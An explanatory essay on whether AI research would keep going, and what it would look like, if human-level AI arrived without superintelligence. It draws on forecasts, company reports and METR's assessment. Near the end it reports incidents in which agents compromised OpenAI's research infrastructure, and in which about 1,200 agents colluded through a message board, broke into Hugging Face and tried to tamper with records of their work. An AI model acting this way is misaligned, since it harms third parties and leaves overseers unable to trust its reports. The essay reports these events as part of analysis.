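# Whether automated AI research continues after human-level AI if superintelligence does not follow

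## What does human-level AI without superintelligence mean?

Human-level AI is AI that can do almost any intellectual task about as well as skilled people, at no greater cost. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best people, and large organisations of people, in nearly every field. Since the 1960s, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that human-level AI would lead to superintelligence, because designing AI systems is itself an intellectual task. Machines that matched people at it could take over the work and build better machines, which would be better designers in turn. The usual name for this outcome is an intelligence explosion, in which AI doing AI research compresses years of advances into months or less.

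AI research here means all work to make AI systems more capable, cheaper, more reliable or safer. Much of it happens at frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It needs both researchers and computing power, or compute. Training compute is used to build a model, inference compute to run it, and experimental compute to test ideas. Full automation is reached when AI systems can do every task in this research without human labour.

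Anyone who expects an intelligence explosion expects AI research both to continue and to produce progress, but these are separate predictions. Research effort is the human and machine labour, compute and money put into research. Research progress means more capable systems, or the same capability for less compute (a gain in algorithmic efficiency). Computer chips show that a steady rate of progress can require increasing effort. For decades the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady exponential rate, known as Moore's law. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others that keeping up this pace now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. For AI, the returns to research effort (r) are the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort.

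### An uneven boundary

Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind call human-level AI artificial general intelligence (AGI) and set it at the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, a little lower than the definition above. They define superintelligence as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and that finishes perhaps ten times sooner. A system that equalled experts across most fields and surpassed them in none would fall in between. So would machines that modestly exceed people at almost all economically meaningful tasks, as described in Second Thoughts' GPT-4-era essay *Intermediate Superintelligence*. Human-level AI without superintelligence therefore covers a wide range of ability, within which AI could improve a good deal.

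The lower edge of the band is not well defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) criticises definitions based on matching human performance because they don't specify which humans, so anyone making a claim can pick the comparison that makes the machine look best. Specifying skilled people and equal cost resolves part of this problem but leaves open which tasks count. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" is not a single threshold.

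Current language models can succeed at very hard tasks and still fail at simple ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) lists among their recent advances a gold-medal performance at the ICPC World Finals, a university programming contest, and AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Yet models of this class can fail to count the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The study tested 18 models on 544 elementary questions, grouped in families of four close variants. The top five models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 percent when credit required consistent success across repeated runs and variants. Nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers from all 18 models involved visual perception. The study used an original question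 only if at least one model in a trial panel got it wrong, so these figures probably overstate how often models fail at simple questions in general.

AI models have more trouble with office work. *ShellBench* (Ewington-Pitsos, 2026) tested 12 models on 100 everyday tasks that involved messy files and conflicting data. The material consisted of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets, receipts and PDFs (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*). The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5 percent of attempts. Office workers would also make mistakes on such tasks, so the score doesn't show how far the model is from human level, but it is far below what OpenAI's models achieve in mathematics.

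Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes the jaggedness to training. A developer can have a model practise programming or mathematics repeatedly, with software checking every answer. For instance, a program can verify any proof written in the formal language Lean. Most white-collar jobs involve other people and the wider world, which nobody knows how to simulate well, so practising them is slow and expensive.

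A machine will reach human level only when it matches people at the tasks it is worst at, and by then it will be far better than people at others. Genewein and colleagues expect this of the first AGI. AI research relies heavily on programming, one of AI's strong areas, so machines might fully automate it before they match people at everything else.

Copying blurs the line between human-level AI and superintelligence. A human-level system is software, so its owners can run as many copies as their compute allows. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of copies, each running far faster than the original, and find it hard to deny that this would amount to superintelligence even if no single copy rose above human level. For superintelligence not to follow, then, individual models must stop improving, and either compute must be too scarce to run copies on that scale or the copies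 must gain little from working together. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open research question whether near-identical models gain much from cooperation.

### The argument that research continues

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, by the statistician Good (1965), is the classic statement of the argument for an intelligence explosion. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, Good argues that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines", and that there "would then unquestionably be" an intelligence explosion. The step from "could" to "would" relies on an unstated assumption that research effort continues. Somebody has to set the machine to this work, supply it and let it carry on.

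Good discussed a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He thought this was not a serious obstacle, since the machine could improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. He considered funding a harder problem. Simulating all the neurons of a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, and he doubted that anyone would put up more than a small fraction of that before the machine existed. He raised this concern only about the first ultraintelligent machine, not its successors.

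Good's argument also has a gap at the start, because it begins with a machine that is already superintelligent. He explains how to get there from human level in a reply to B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with human intelligence would be pointless because it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good conceded that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical, but guessed that at double the cost it could probably be ultraintelligent. If doubling the spending does not produce an ultraintelligent machine, the intelligence explosion never starts. Bowden's objection would be weaker today, though, because human-level AI as defined here costs no more than the people it replaces.

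In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) restated the argument as explicit premises. He defines AI as at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ as more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, and that if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. He qualifies each premise with "absent defeaters".

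Chalmers argues that AI will probably lead to AI+ because people are likely to build AI by an extendible method, meaning one they can easily improve, as they have improved almost every program so far. Biological reproduction reliably produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because people can't produce geniuses by getting better at it. He argues that AI+ will then lead to AI++ because a system more intelligent than its makers can build something more intelligent than they could. Its product can do the same, and enough repetitions result in superintelligence.

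Every link requires both the ability to build a better system and the use of that ability. For the ability, Chalmers relies on a "proportionality thesis" that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. This thesis concerns progress, and it could be false. In Chalmers's example, a 10 percent gain leads to a 5 percent gain, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Those gains compound to no more than about 21 percent above the starting point, however many generations of machines keep trying.

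The use of the ability is true by definition. Absent defeaters, a system will manifest its capacities, and a defeater is whatever prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Continued research effort is thus inside the phrase "absent defeaters", and the argument gives no independent reason to expect it. Chalmers sorts the defeaters into two groups:

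- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a war, some other disaster, or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters are a lack of will or a contrary will. Most people may not want AI+, governments may block it by legal, financial or military means, and AI+ systems may decline to build successors, because their designers made them so or because they judge successors to be against their interests.

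Chalmers considers motivational defeaters the most likely kind. He grants that a single AI+ with a strong wish to create greater AI+ would be enough to overcome them if it came first. If it came later, other AI+ systems might keep it under control.

Chalmers does not count diminishing returns as a defeater, because they limit the ability itself. The distinction is useful, but in practice results affect motives. A company whose gains have shrunk from 10 percent to 2.5 percent has less reason to pay for the next round. Chalmers does not explore this connection.

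*Will Superhuman AI be created?* (2022), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, adds economic reasons to expect superhuman AI. Seven of the ten steps in its argument concern feasibility. Human-level intelligence is physically possible because human brains have it, and there is no known reason to think brains are near the limit. Computers also have advantages that brains lack, such as clock speeds some ten million times the fastest rate at which neurons fire. Current AI systems already do many human-like tasks, which suggests that similar methods could go further. The other three steps concern incentives. Superhuman AI would be worth at least as much as the global labour market, and its creators could capture a substantial part of that value, as other software companies do, so somebody would probably build it.

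Here the assumption of continued effort is the incentive step, which AI Impacts itself calls "relatively uncertain" because social or legal consequences could cancel the profit. The argument has two other weaknesses as a forecast of superintelligence. First, AI Impacts counts a set of systems as superhuman if together they reach human level at virtually all tasks and substantially exceed it at some. Uneven human-level AI already fits that description, so the conclusion could come true even if superintelligence never arrives. Second, whoever builds human-level AI can already compete for the world's wages, so the incentive for further research is the additional value of going further. That value may be very large, but the size of the labour market does not measure it.

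### How superintelligence might fail to follow

It could fail to follow in four ways:

- Improvements get too hard to find, and each advance takes more work than the last until further work yields almost nothing.
- Inputs run short, because the supply of chips, energy, data or time for experiments cannot keep up with what the research needs.
- Backers withdraw the money once they no longer expect further gains to repay the cost.
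- People forbid the research, by law, by international agreement or by the developers' own decision.

Genewein and colleagues include versions of all of these among the possible bottlenecks between AGI and superintelligence, and describe a force that could offset each one. More capable machines may make research more efficient, revenue from AI may pay for more chips and energy, and international rivalry may override attempts to slow down. They leave open how strong each bottleneck is.

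Progress fades when its growth rate falls while research continues, which happens if improvements become too hard to find. Effort stalls when its inputs stop growing or someone withdraws them, as with shortages, lost funding or a ban, and progress then suffers. Fading progress can also cause a stall if disappointed backers leave, but it doesn't have to. As chip improvements became harder to find, the industry kept hiring more researchers for half a century.

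The length of the delay before superintelligence also matters. If superintelligence came six months after human-level AI, budgets, staff and laws would hardly have changed, and the research would have continued because nobody had time to stop it. The question has little content unless the delay lasts decades. Chalmers stipulates that "soon after" means within decades, so superintelligence that arrived fifteen years after human-level AI would still fit the original argument. Second Thoughts expects the intermediate period to last years, "if not decades", and not necessarily to end in an explosion. In that time, data centre owners would have to replace their chips several times, investors would have seen their returns or given up on them, and governments would have changed, so the research would continue only if people repeatedly decided to keep paying for it.

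## How much AI research do machines do today?

By late 2026, AI models wrote most of the code at Anthropic. OpenAI's agents, models that run programs and edit files on their own, finished nearly half of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that researchers gave them. People still chose the research problems and decided which results to trust. Most of the figures come from these two companies, which measure their own staff and models and often use another model as the judge. The main outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models.

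### Code and delegated tasks

According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's Claude models wrote more than 80 percent of the code that staff merged into its codebase as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic previewed its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. The 80 percent figure probably understates the share of machine-written code a little, because Anthropic's method misses some of Claude's lines and the remainder includes files that other software generates. Company leaders have put the share at 90 percent or more when they include scripts and experimental code.

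The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines and not their quality. Some of the code also does jobs that would otherwise have gone undone. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save four years of research, since nobody was going to spend that long on them.

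In August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the merged code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), but that share doesn't show how much direction or correction Claude needed. Anthropic measures this roughly by counting a coding session as a success if Claude clearly finished the task without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another Claude model judged the sessions, and people still set the tasks.

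In its first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to the second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026), agents at OpenAI completed without help an estimated 46 percent of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March.

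The average covers a wide range of success rates. Agents succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports the second figure as a 75 percent failure rate and quotes OpenAI as saying that humans are "still central to AI development".

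Such success rates depend on which tasks researchers choose to give agents. A rate can rise because researchers have learned what agents are good at, and it can understate progress if they respond to better agents by giving them harder work. In OpenAI's September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and the company left out inconclusive cases. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed at least one human intervention.

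OpenAI also measures how much its researchers use agents. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday, counting eight hours as a workday. Until June, agents worked fewer total hours than people. In mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and a tenth of researchers used more than $7,000. In the November report, the daily median was $2,400, which would come to about $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. Udinmwen reports daily use of up to $23,000.

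These sums measure research effort, and they could keep rising even if the results did not. OpenAI reports that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but cautions that its compute had also grown considerably since 2025, so it cannot attribute the whole increase to agents.

### Choosing what to try

Models do best when someone else has set the goal. With each new release, Anthropic gives its model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 sped the program up by an average of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview by about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a speed-up of 4 times. The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is, so it does not predict savings on real training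 runs, but it is a fair way to compare models with each other and with people.

In another experiment, Anthropic had a group of agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic scored methods by how far they closed the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute, and designed every experiment themselves. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

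Anthropic thinks people still have an advantage in research "taste", the ability to pick good problems and promising experiments. To test this, the company found 129 moments in real research sessions where the researcher had gone wrong. It showed models the work up to that point and asked them for the next step. A model that could see how the session ended then judged whether the human or the AI had the better idea. Anthropic's best model won 51 percent of these comparisons in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher had already made a strong choice, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

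Models also fall short of experts at judging which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models and experienced researchers preferred the same proposal in 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Human researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed with them 60 percent of the time, not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Because the test scores agreement, a model would lose points for recognizing merit that the experts missed. Still, nobody has shown that current models can set a research agenda as well as the people who now do it.

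### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose a research project takes people 100 days, and AI learns to do 80 percent of the work instantly. People still need 20 days for the rest, so the project goes five times faster, and further improvement in the automated part cannot speed it up any more. If AI instead did its share at ten times human speed, that share would take 8 days. The whole project would then take 28 days, about 3.6 times faster than before.

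In general, if machines do a fraction *p* of the work *s* times faster, the whole goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law. When *s* is very large, the limit is 1 / (1 − *p*), so the last few percent matter most:

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

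The law's effect is already visible at Anthropic, where human review has become a bottleneck because Claude writes code faster than people can review it.

The fraction in the formula is the share of time the work took before it was automated, but the companies report other measures. If programming took 30 percent of a researcher's time and AI now did all of it instantly, research would go at most about 1.4 times as fast, even though machines wrote 100 percent of the code. The share of tasks that agents complete can also overstate the speedup, because the tasks they fail may be the long ones.

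Kwa, a researcher at METR, nevertheless argues that the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic implies a substantial speed-up (Kwa 2026). All the economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents alone made researchers there more than twice as productive. This assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful if coding agents write longer code than people for the same job. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

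In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true figure to be somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI tools had made them three times as fast at the median, but had multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2. The difference may arise because people spend some of the time they save on less useful work.

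Even the lower figures are hard to trust, because people are poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic had used in its February 2026 risk report, and concluded that the survey gave little evidence about the overall level of risk. Its criticisms included the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic had framed them.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

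METR's November assessment measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving, rather than inferring progress from code or opinions. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, 2026. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or to the unreleased models themselves.

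METR is funded by donations and took no payment for the assessment, but Anthropic gave it free AI use, which it spent mostly on analysing the data. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it invited METR in.

The main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. METR estimated that the score had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

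The interval covers statistical error only. When METR changed how it analysed the benchmarks, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR thinks this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later growth, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment shared this view.

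Whether AI progress appears to be accelerating depends on whether unreleased models are counted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) observes that the public models alone also fit a single jump in progress, with Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged pace. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, AI that builds its own successors.) The scores of internal models do not fit that explanation, but outsiders can't check this because they can't test those models.

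The acceleration could have causes other than AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, but considers this very uncertain and thinks other factors probably influenced the first rise in late 2025. If the causes' effects are additive, progress without AI's help would now run at about 1.2 times the old rate, rather than 1.9 times.

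Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and it published its main conclusions freely. It adds that much of the redacted evidence can plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The reasons for the 80 percent figure were also redacted, which makes it the hardest number in the assessment to check.

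Anthropic had been more cautious in the risk report it published in August, saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. METR also read a private version, where the central estimate was just under twofold, according to Brinsa. In that version, Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the leading indicators.

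The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats progress as dramatically accelerated once it is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, provided that AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic has crossed this threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of July 15 were low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the company's early warning threshold.

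Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that if algorithms supplied half of earlier progress and compute keeps growing as before, algorithmic progress has to become three times as fast for overall progress to double in pace. If algorithms supplied two-thirds, it has to become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three times to allow for uncertainty.

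Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally, so algorithmic progress rises with the square root of labour. Under that assumption, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the present labour multiple to perhaps ten. Informal reports from Anthropic staff put it at about twelve.

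The match is less impressive than it looks. Anthropic expected its staff's earlier estimate of four to be too high, and Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumption about compute. If labour counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, the same steps would give about three to five times as much labour instead of four to nine. By Amdahl's law, a tenfold speed-up means that at most a tenth of researchers' former work is still done at human speed. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's agents failing more than half of tasks that take a few hours, although those are another company's models and tasks.

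Even if AI help produces a doubling, whether the acceleration can sustain itself depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find.

### What is missing for full automation

Agents still have trouble with long projects. METR measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take a skilled person. According to Anthropic, this length grew from about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later, and it has recently doubled about every four months. A research project can take months, and a researcher who succeeded at each step only half the time would rarely finish one. METR found that Mythos Preview could handle tasks of at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's tests could measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that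 such abilities are also getting harder to measure, so it may be difficult to tell when machines can do the rest of AI research.

Someone also has to check the work, and Anthropic now has a Claude model review proposed changes to its code. When the company tested the model on past failures of its claude.ai website, it found that the model would have caught about a third of the bugs responsible. Human reviewers had missed those bugs, so the model is useful to them, but it would not be enough to replace them.

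Machines contribute least to deciding what to do. When OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research work, high-level planning made up a minimal fraction. People set the priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up a system, pause it or release it. The company may choose to leave some of these decisions to people even if models could make them well.

Anthropic argues that better judgement may not be essential for faster progress. Ideas as important as the transformer, the design behind current language models, arrive years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, and models already do this work well. If people spent nearly all their time setting direction, each could steer far more work than before. This is a good argument that partial automation can speed research up a great deal, but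 it gives no reason to think that research could continue without the people who steer it.

OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The company says it would work "under human supervision", so people would still do part of the research even if OpenAI meets the goal.

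## What would AI research look like if machines could do all of it?

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*). Copies of a model would propose ideas, write code, run experiments and train the next model. This is still some way off. At Anthropic, machines completed 26 percent of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. A fully automated lab would probably have many more researchers than any company has now, but they would have to share a limited number of chips.

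### The size of the workforce

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many machine researchers a single company could run. They count the work in tokens, the short words and pieces of words that language models read and write:

- OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate on the order of 10¹³ tokens (ten trillion) a day.
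- On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models generated an average of 5 × 10⁵ tokens (500,000) in runs of up to eight hours. Chan and colleagues take this as the equivalent of one day's work by a human researcher.
- Ten trillion divided by 500,000 is 2 × 10⁷, so OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers.

The number of tokens in a researcher-day could be ten times higher or lower, anywhere from 2 million to 200 million. Frontier developers now employ thousands of researchers.

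The method comes from *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 400,000 to about 300 million. It also estimated that OpenAI's customers alone used around 20 trillion tokens a day, which is more than the total capacity that Chan and colleagues assume. So 20 million is the number of researchers OpenAI could run if it stopped serving customers.

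If a tenth of the compute went to research, it would generate 10¹² tokens a day, enough for 2 million researchers (range 200,000 to 20 million). The tenth is only an illustration, and research is using more and more compute. Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the work coding agents do for OpenAI's researchers, valued at customer prices, has recently doubled about every month.

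Chan and colleagues also assume that expert-level systems will cost about as much to run as today's. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, a researcher-day of 500,000 tokens costs $5. A software engineer might earn $50 to $100 an hour, so human-level AI could cost about a hundred times that much to run before it became more expensive than a person.

Current agents seem to cost far more than $5 a day. OpenAI's August figures imply that the average researcher used about three agent-workdays of AI a day, at a total cost of at least $900 or so, which is about $300 or more per eight-hour agent-workday. An agent may do several days of human work in that time, which would narrow the gap. But if it does only one day's work, a tenth of OpenAI's compute would support roughly 30,000 machine researchers, not 2 million.

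The lower figure is closer to the forecast in the Foundation for American Innovation's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026) that each frontier developer's effective workforce will grow from thousands to tens of thousands, and then to hundreds of thousands, within a year or two. Even 30,000 researchers would be several times as many as a frontier developer has now, and the number would rise as models became cheaper to run.

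### One round of research

Suppose an automated lab wants to halve the cost of running its model without making the model worse. People might still set that goal. The lab would begin with ideas for changing the model's design, training data or software. Machines can already do this on a small scale. Chan and colleagues describe an automated system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop, where standards can be lower than at the main conference.

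Ideas would be plentiful, but many would be the same, since copies of one model are likely to think alike. *Academia x Industry* (2026), a paper about chip research with AI agents, warns that parallel projects may rediscover the same innovations and so get less out of the money spent. Human researchers have this problem too. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) conservatively estimate that a hundred times as many researchers would make research only about thirty times as fast. An automated lab could avoid some duplication by giving every copy a record of what the others had tried.

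Machines would then write the code for the most promising ideas and test them on small models. People would have little to do at this stage. Several teams at OpenAI have held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments. Attendance has fallen in 2026, apparently because agents are good at troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.

The lab would be short of chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, a common Nvidia chip, and used 56 percent of them for training and experiments. That is about 600,000 chips, or 200 for each person on a research staff of 3,000. Two million machine researchers would have less than a third of a chip each. They would have to think much longer about each experiment than people do now. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect that it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions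 of years of human work to designing the most useful experiments and analysing the results.

A change that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so the lab would repeat the test at larger and larger sizes. Machines could run these tests and predict from the trend how the change would perform at full scale. The lab would have enough compute for only a few large tests, and nobody knows how well small ones can replace them. Because large tests use so much compute, a person might still have to approve them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) divides AI research into more than sixty tasks, in the style of a US government database of occupations, and lists deciding whether to scale up a training recipe as an example of a task that requires "taste".

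The changes that survived would go into a full training run, which can take three months or more. Machines would monitor the run, catch faults and restart it when it failed. People would replace broken equipment until robots could do it. People might also keep the authority to stop the run. OpenAI used that authority in July 2026, pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

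Time is the scarce resource during a training run, because adding researchers can't make the run finish much sooner. The extra researchers could work on other projects in the meantime. The lab could also skip some full runs and keep improving an existing model with further training, although Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far that can go.

After training, machines would check whether the new model was as good as the old one and cost half as much to run. They would also look for dangerous or dishonest behaviour. The results would be hard to trust, since the machines doing the tests might have the same faults as the model. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents coordinated through a makeshift message board, broke into the AI company Hugging Face to obtain private information and tried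 to tamper with the records of their work.

People would have good reason to check the results themselves, but they could read only a small part of them. If 2 million machine researchers each wrote one page a day, each member of a human staff of 3,000 would need to read almost 700 pages a day to cover everything. People would have to rely on samples, summaries by other machines, or tests simple enough for a person to verify.

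Finally, the lab would release the model. Machines could write the documentation, run the service and answer customers' questions, while company leaders or regulators might still decide whether to release it. Customers would then compete with the researchers for compute. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that divides all its compute between customers, safety research and capability research. If the developer pauses capability research, it can give the freed compute to customers or to safety research.

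In the example, the new model would relieve the shortage. Because it would need half as much computing power to run, the same chips could serve the same customers and run more than twice as many researchers. The lab could put the new model to work on research almost immediately, so the next round would start with a larger workforce.

Under full automation, people would work in this cycle only by choice or because the law required it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines research as automatable once AI can make improvements as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. Companies might still employ people after that point because of regulation or slow adoption.

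The cycle might also change, since it describes how people do research. Epoch AI warns that future systems may make progress in ways that don't resemble human research at all. For instance, they might never write a memo about their findings if they had better ways to communicate with each other. They would still need chips and time to train models, however they organised the work.

### What is left to research if models stop getting smarter

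If general capability stopped rising, an automated lab could still make AI cheaper, more reliable and safer, build specialised models and robots, and design better chips.

The clearest example of research that could continue is work on making AI cheaper. Cunningham and colleagues point out that algorithmic efficiency could keep improving, and even accelerate, under a hard ceiling on capability. They report that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Most of that gain probably came from work on better models, though, so it shows that efficiency can keep improving at a fixed level of ability, but not that anyone would pay for this research without the prospect of better models.

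Running costs have fallen even faster. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task, partly because of better hardware. They calculate that at the current pace, efficiency gains alone would make a fully automated workforce a hundred times larger within months or years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

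Efficiency would also matter more to the research itself than it does now. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI's contribution to research using the share of research tasks that AI can do and its output per unit of compute on those tasks. The paper assumes that the share always stays below 100 percent, but under full automation it would be 100 percent and could not rise further. If individual models also stopped getting better at the tasks, the lab could do more research only by getting more chips or using less compute per task.

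Reliability would be another goal, since human-level systems would make mistakes, as people do. If a project has 100 steps and any error ruins it, a system that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will complete 37 percent of projects. At 99.9 percent, it will complete 90 percent. A model's mistakes could also do more harm than a person's, because every copy of the model might make the same one. But a large enough gain in reliability would count as a gain in capability, so a strict ceiling on capability would limit this work too.

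Safety research would also have plenty of problems to work on. Chan and colleagues note that nobody has found a reliable way to use AI systems to oversee other AI systems, and that recent models are harder to oversee than earlier ones. OpenAI expects that an automated AI researcher could also work on safety. A plateau might make safety research easier, because researchers could study the same kind of system for years instead of starting again with each generation.

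Even if general capability reached a limit, specialised models could still be far better than people at individual tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Scientists have used it to predict more than 200 million structures, which would arguably have taken millions of researcher-years with laboratory methods. Specialised models might also help with many other scientific and industrial problems.

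Robotics would still be an unsolved research problem, because human-level AI only has to match people at intellectual tasks. A system could design a machine as well as an engineer but be unable to assemble it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that simulations could often replace physical experiments in robotics, and that robots could later carry out experiments in other fields. Chan and colleagues suggest that robots might also automate chip production.

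AI already helps to design chips, and better chips would support all the other research. Progress in chips would be slower than in software, because manufacturing and construction usually take years after a new design is finished. A fully automated lab could produce designs much faster than factories could make them.

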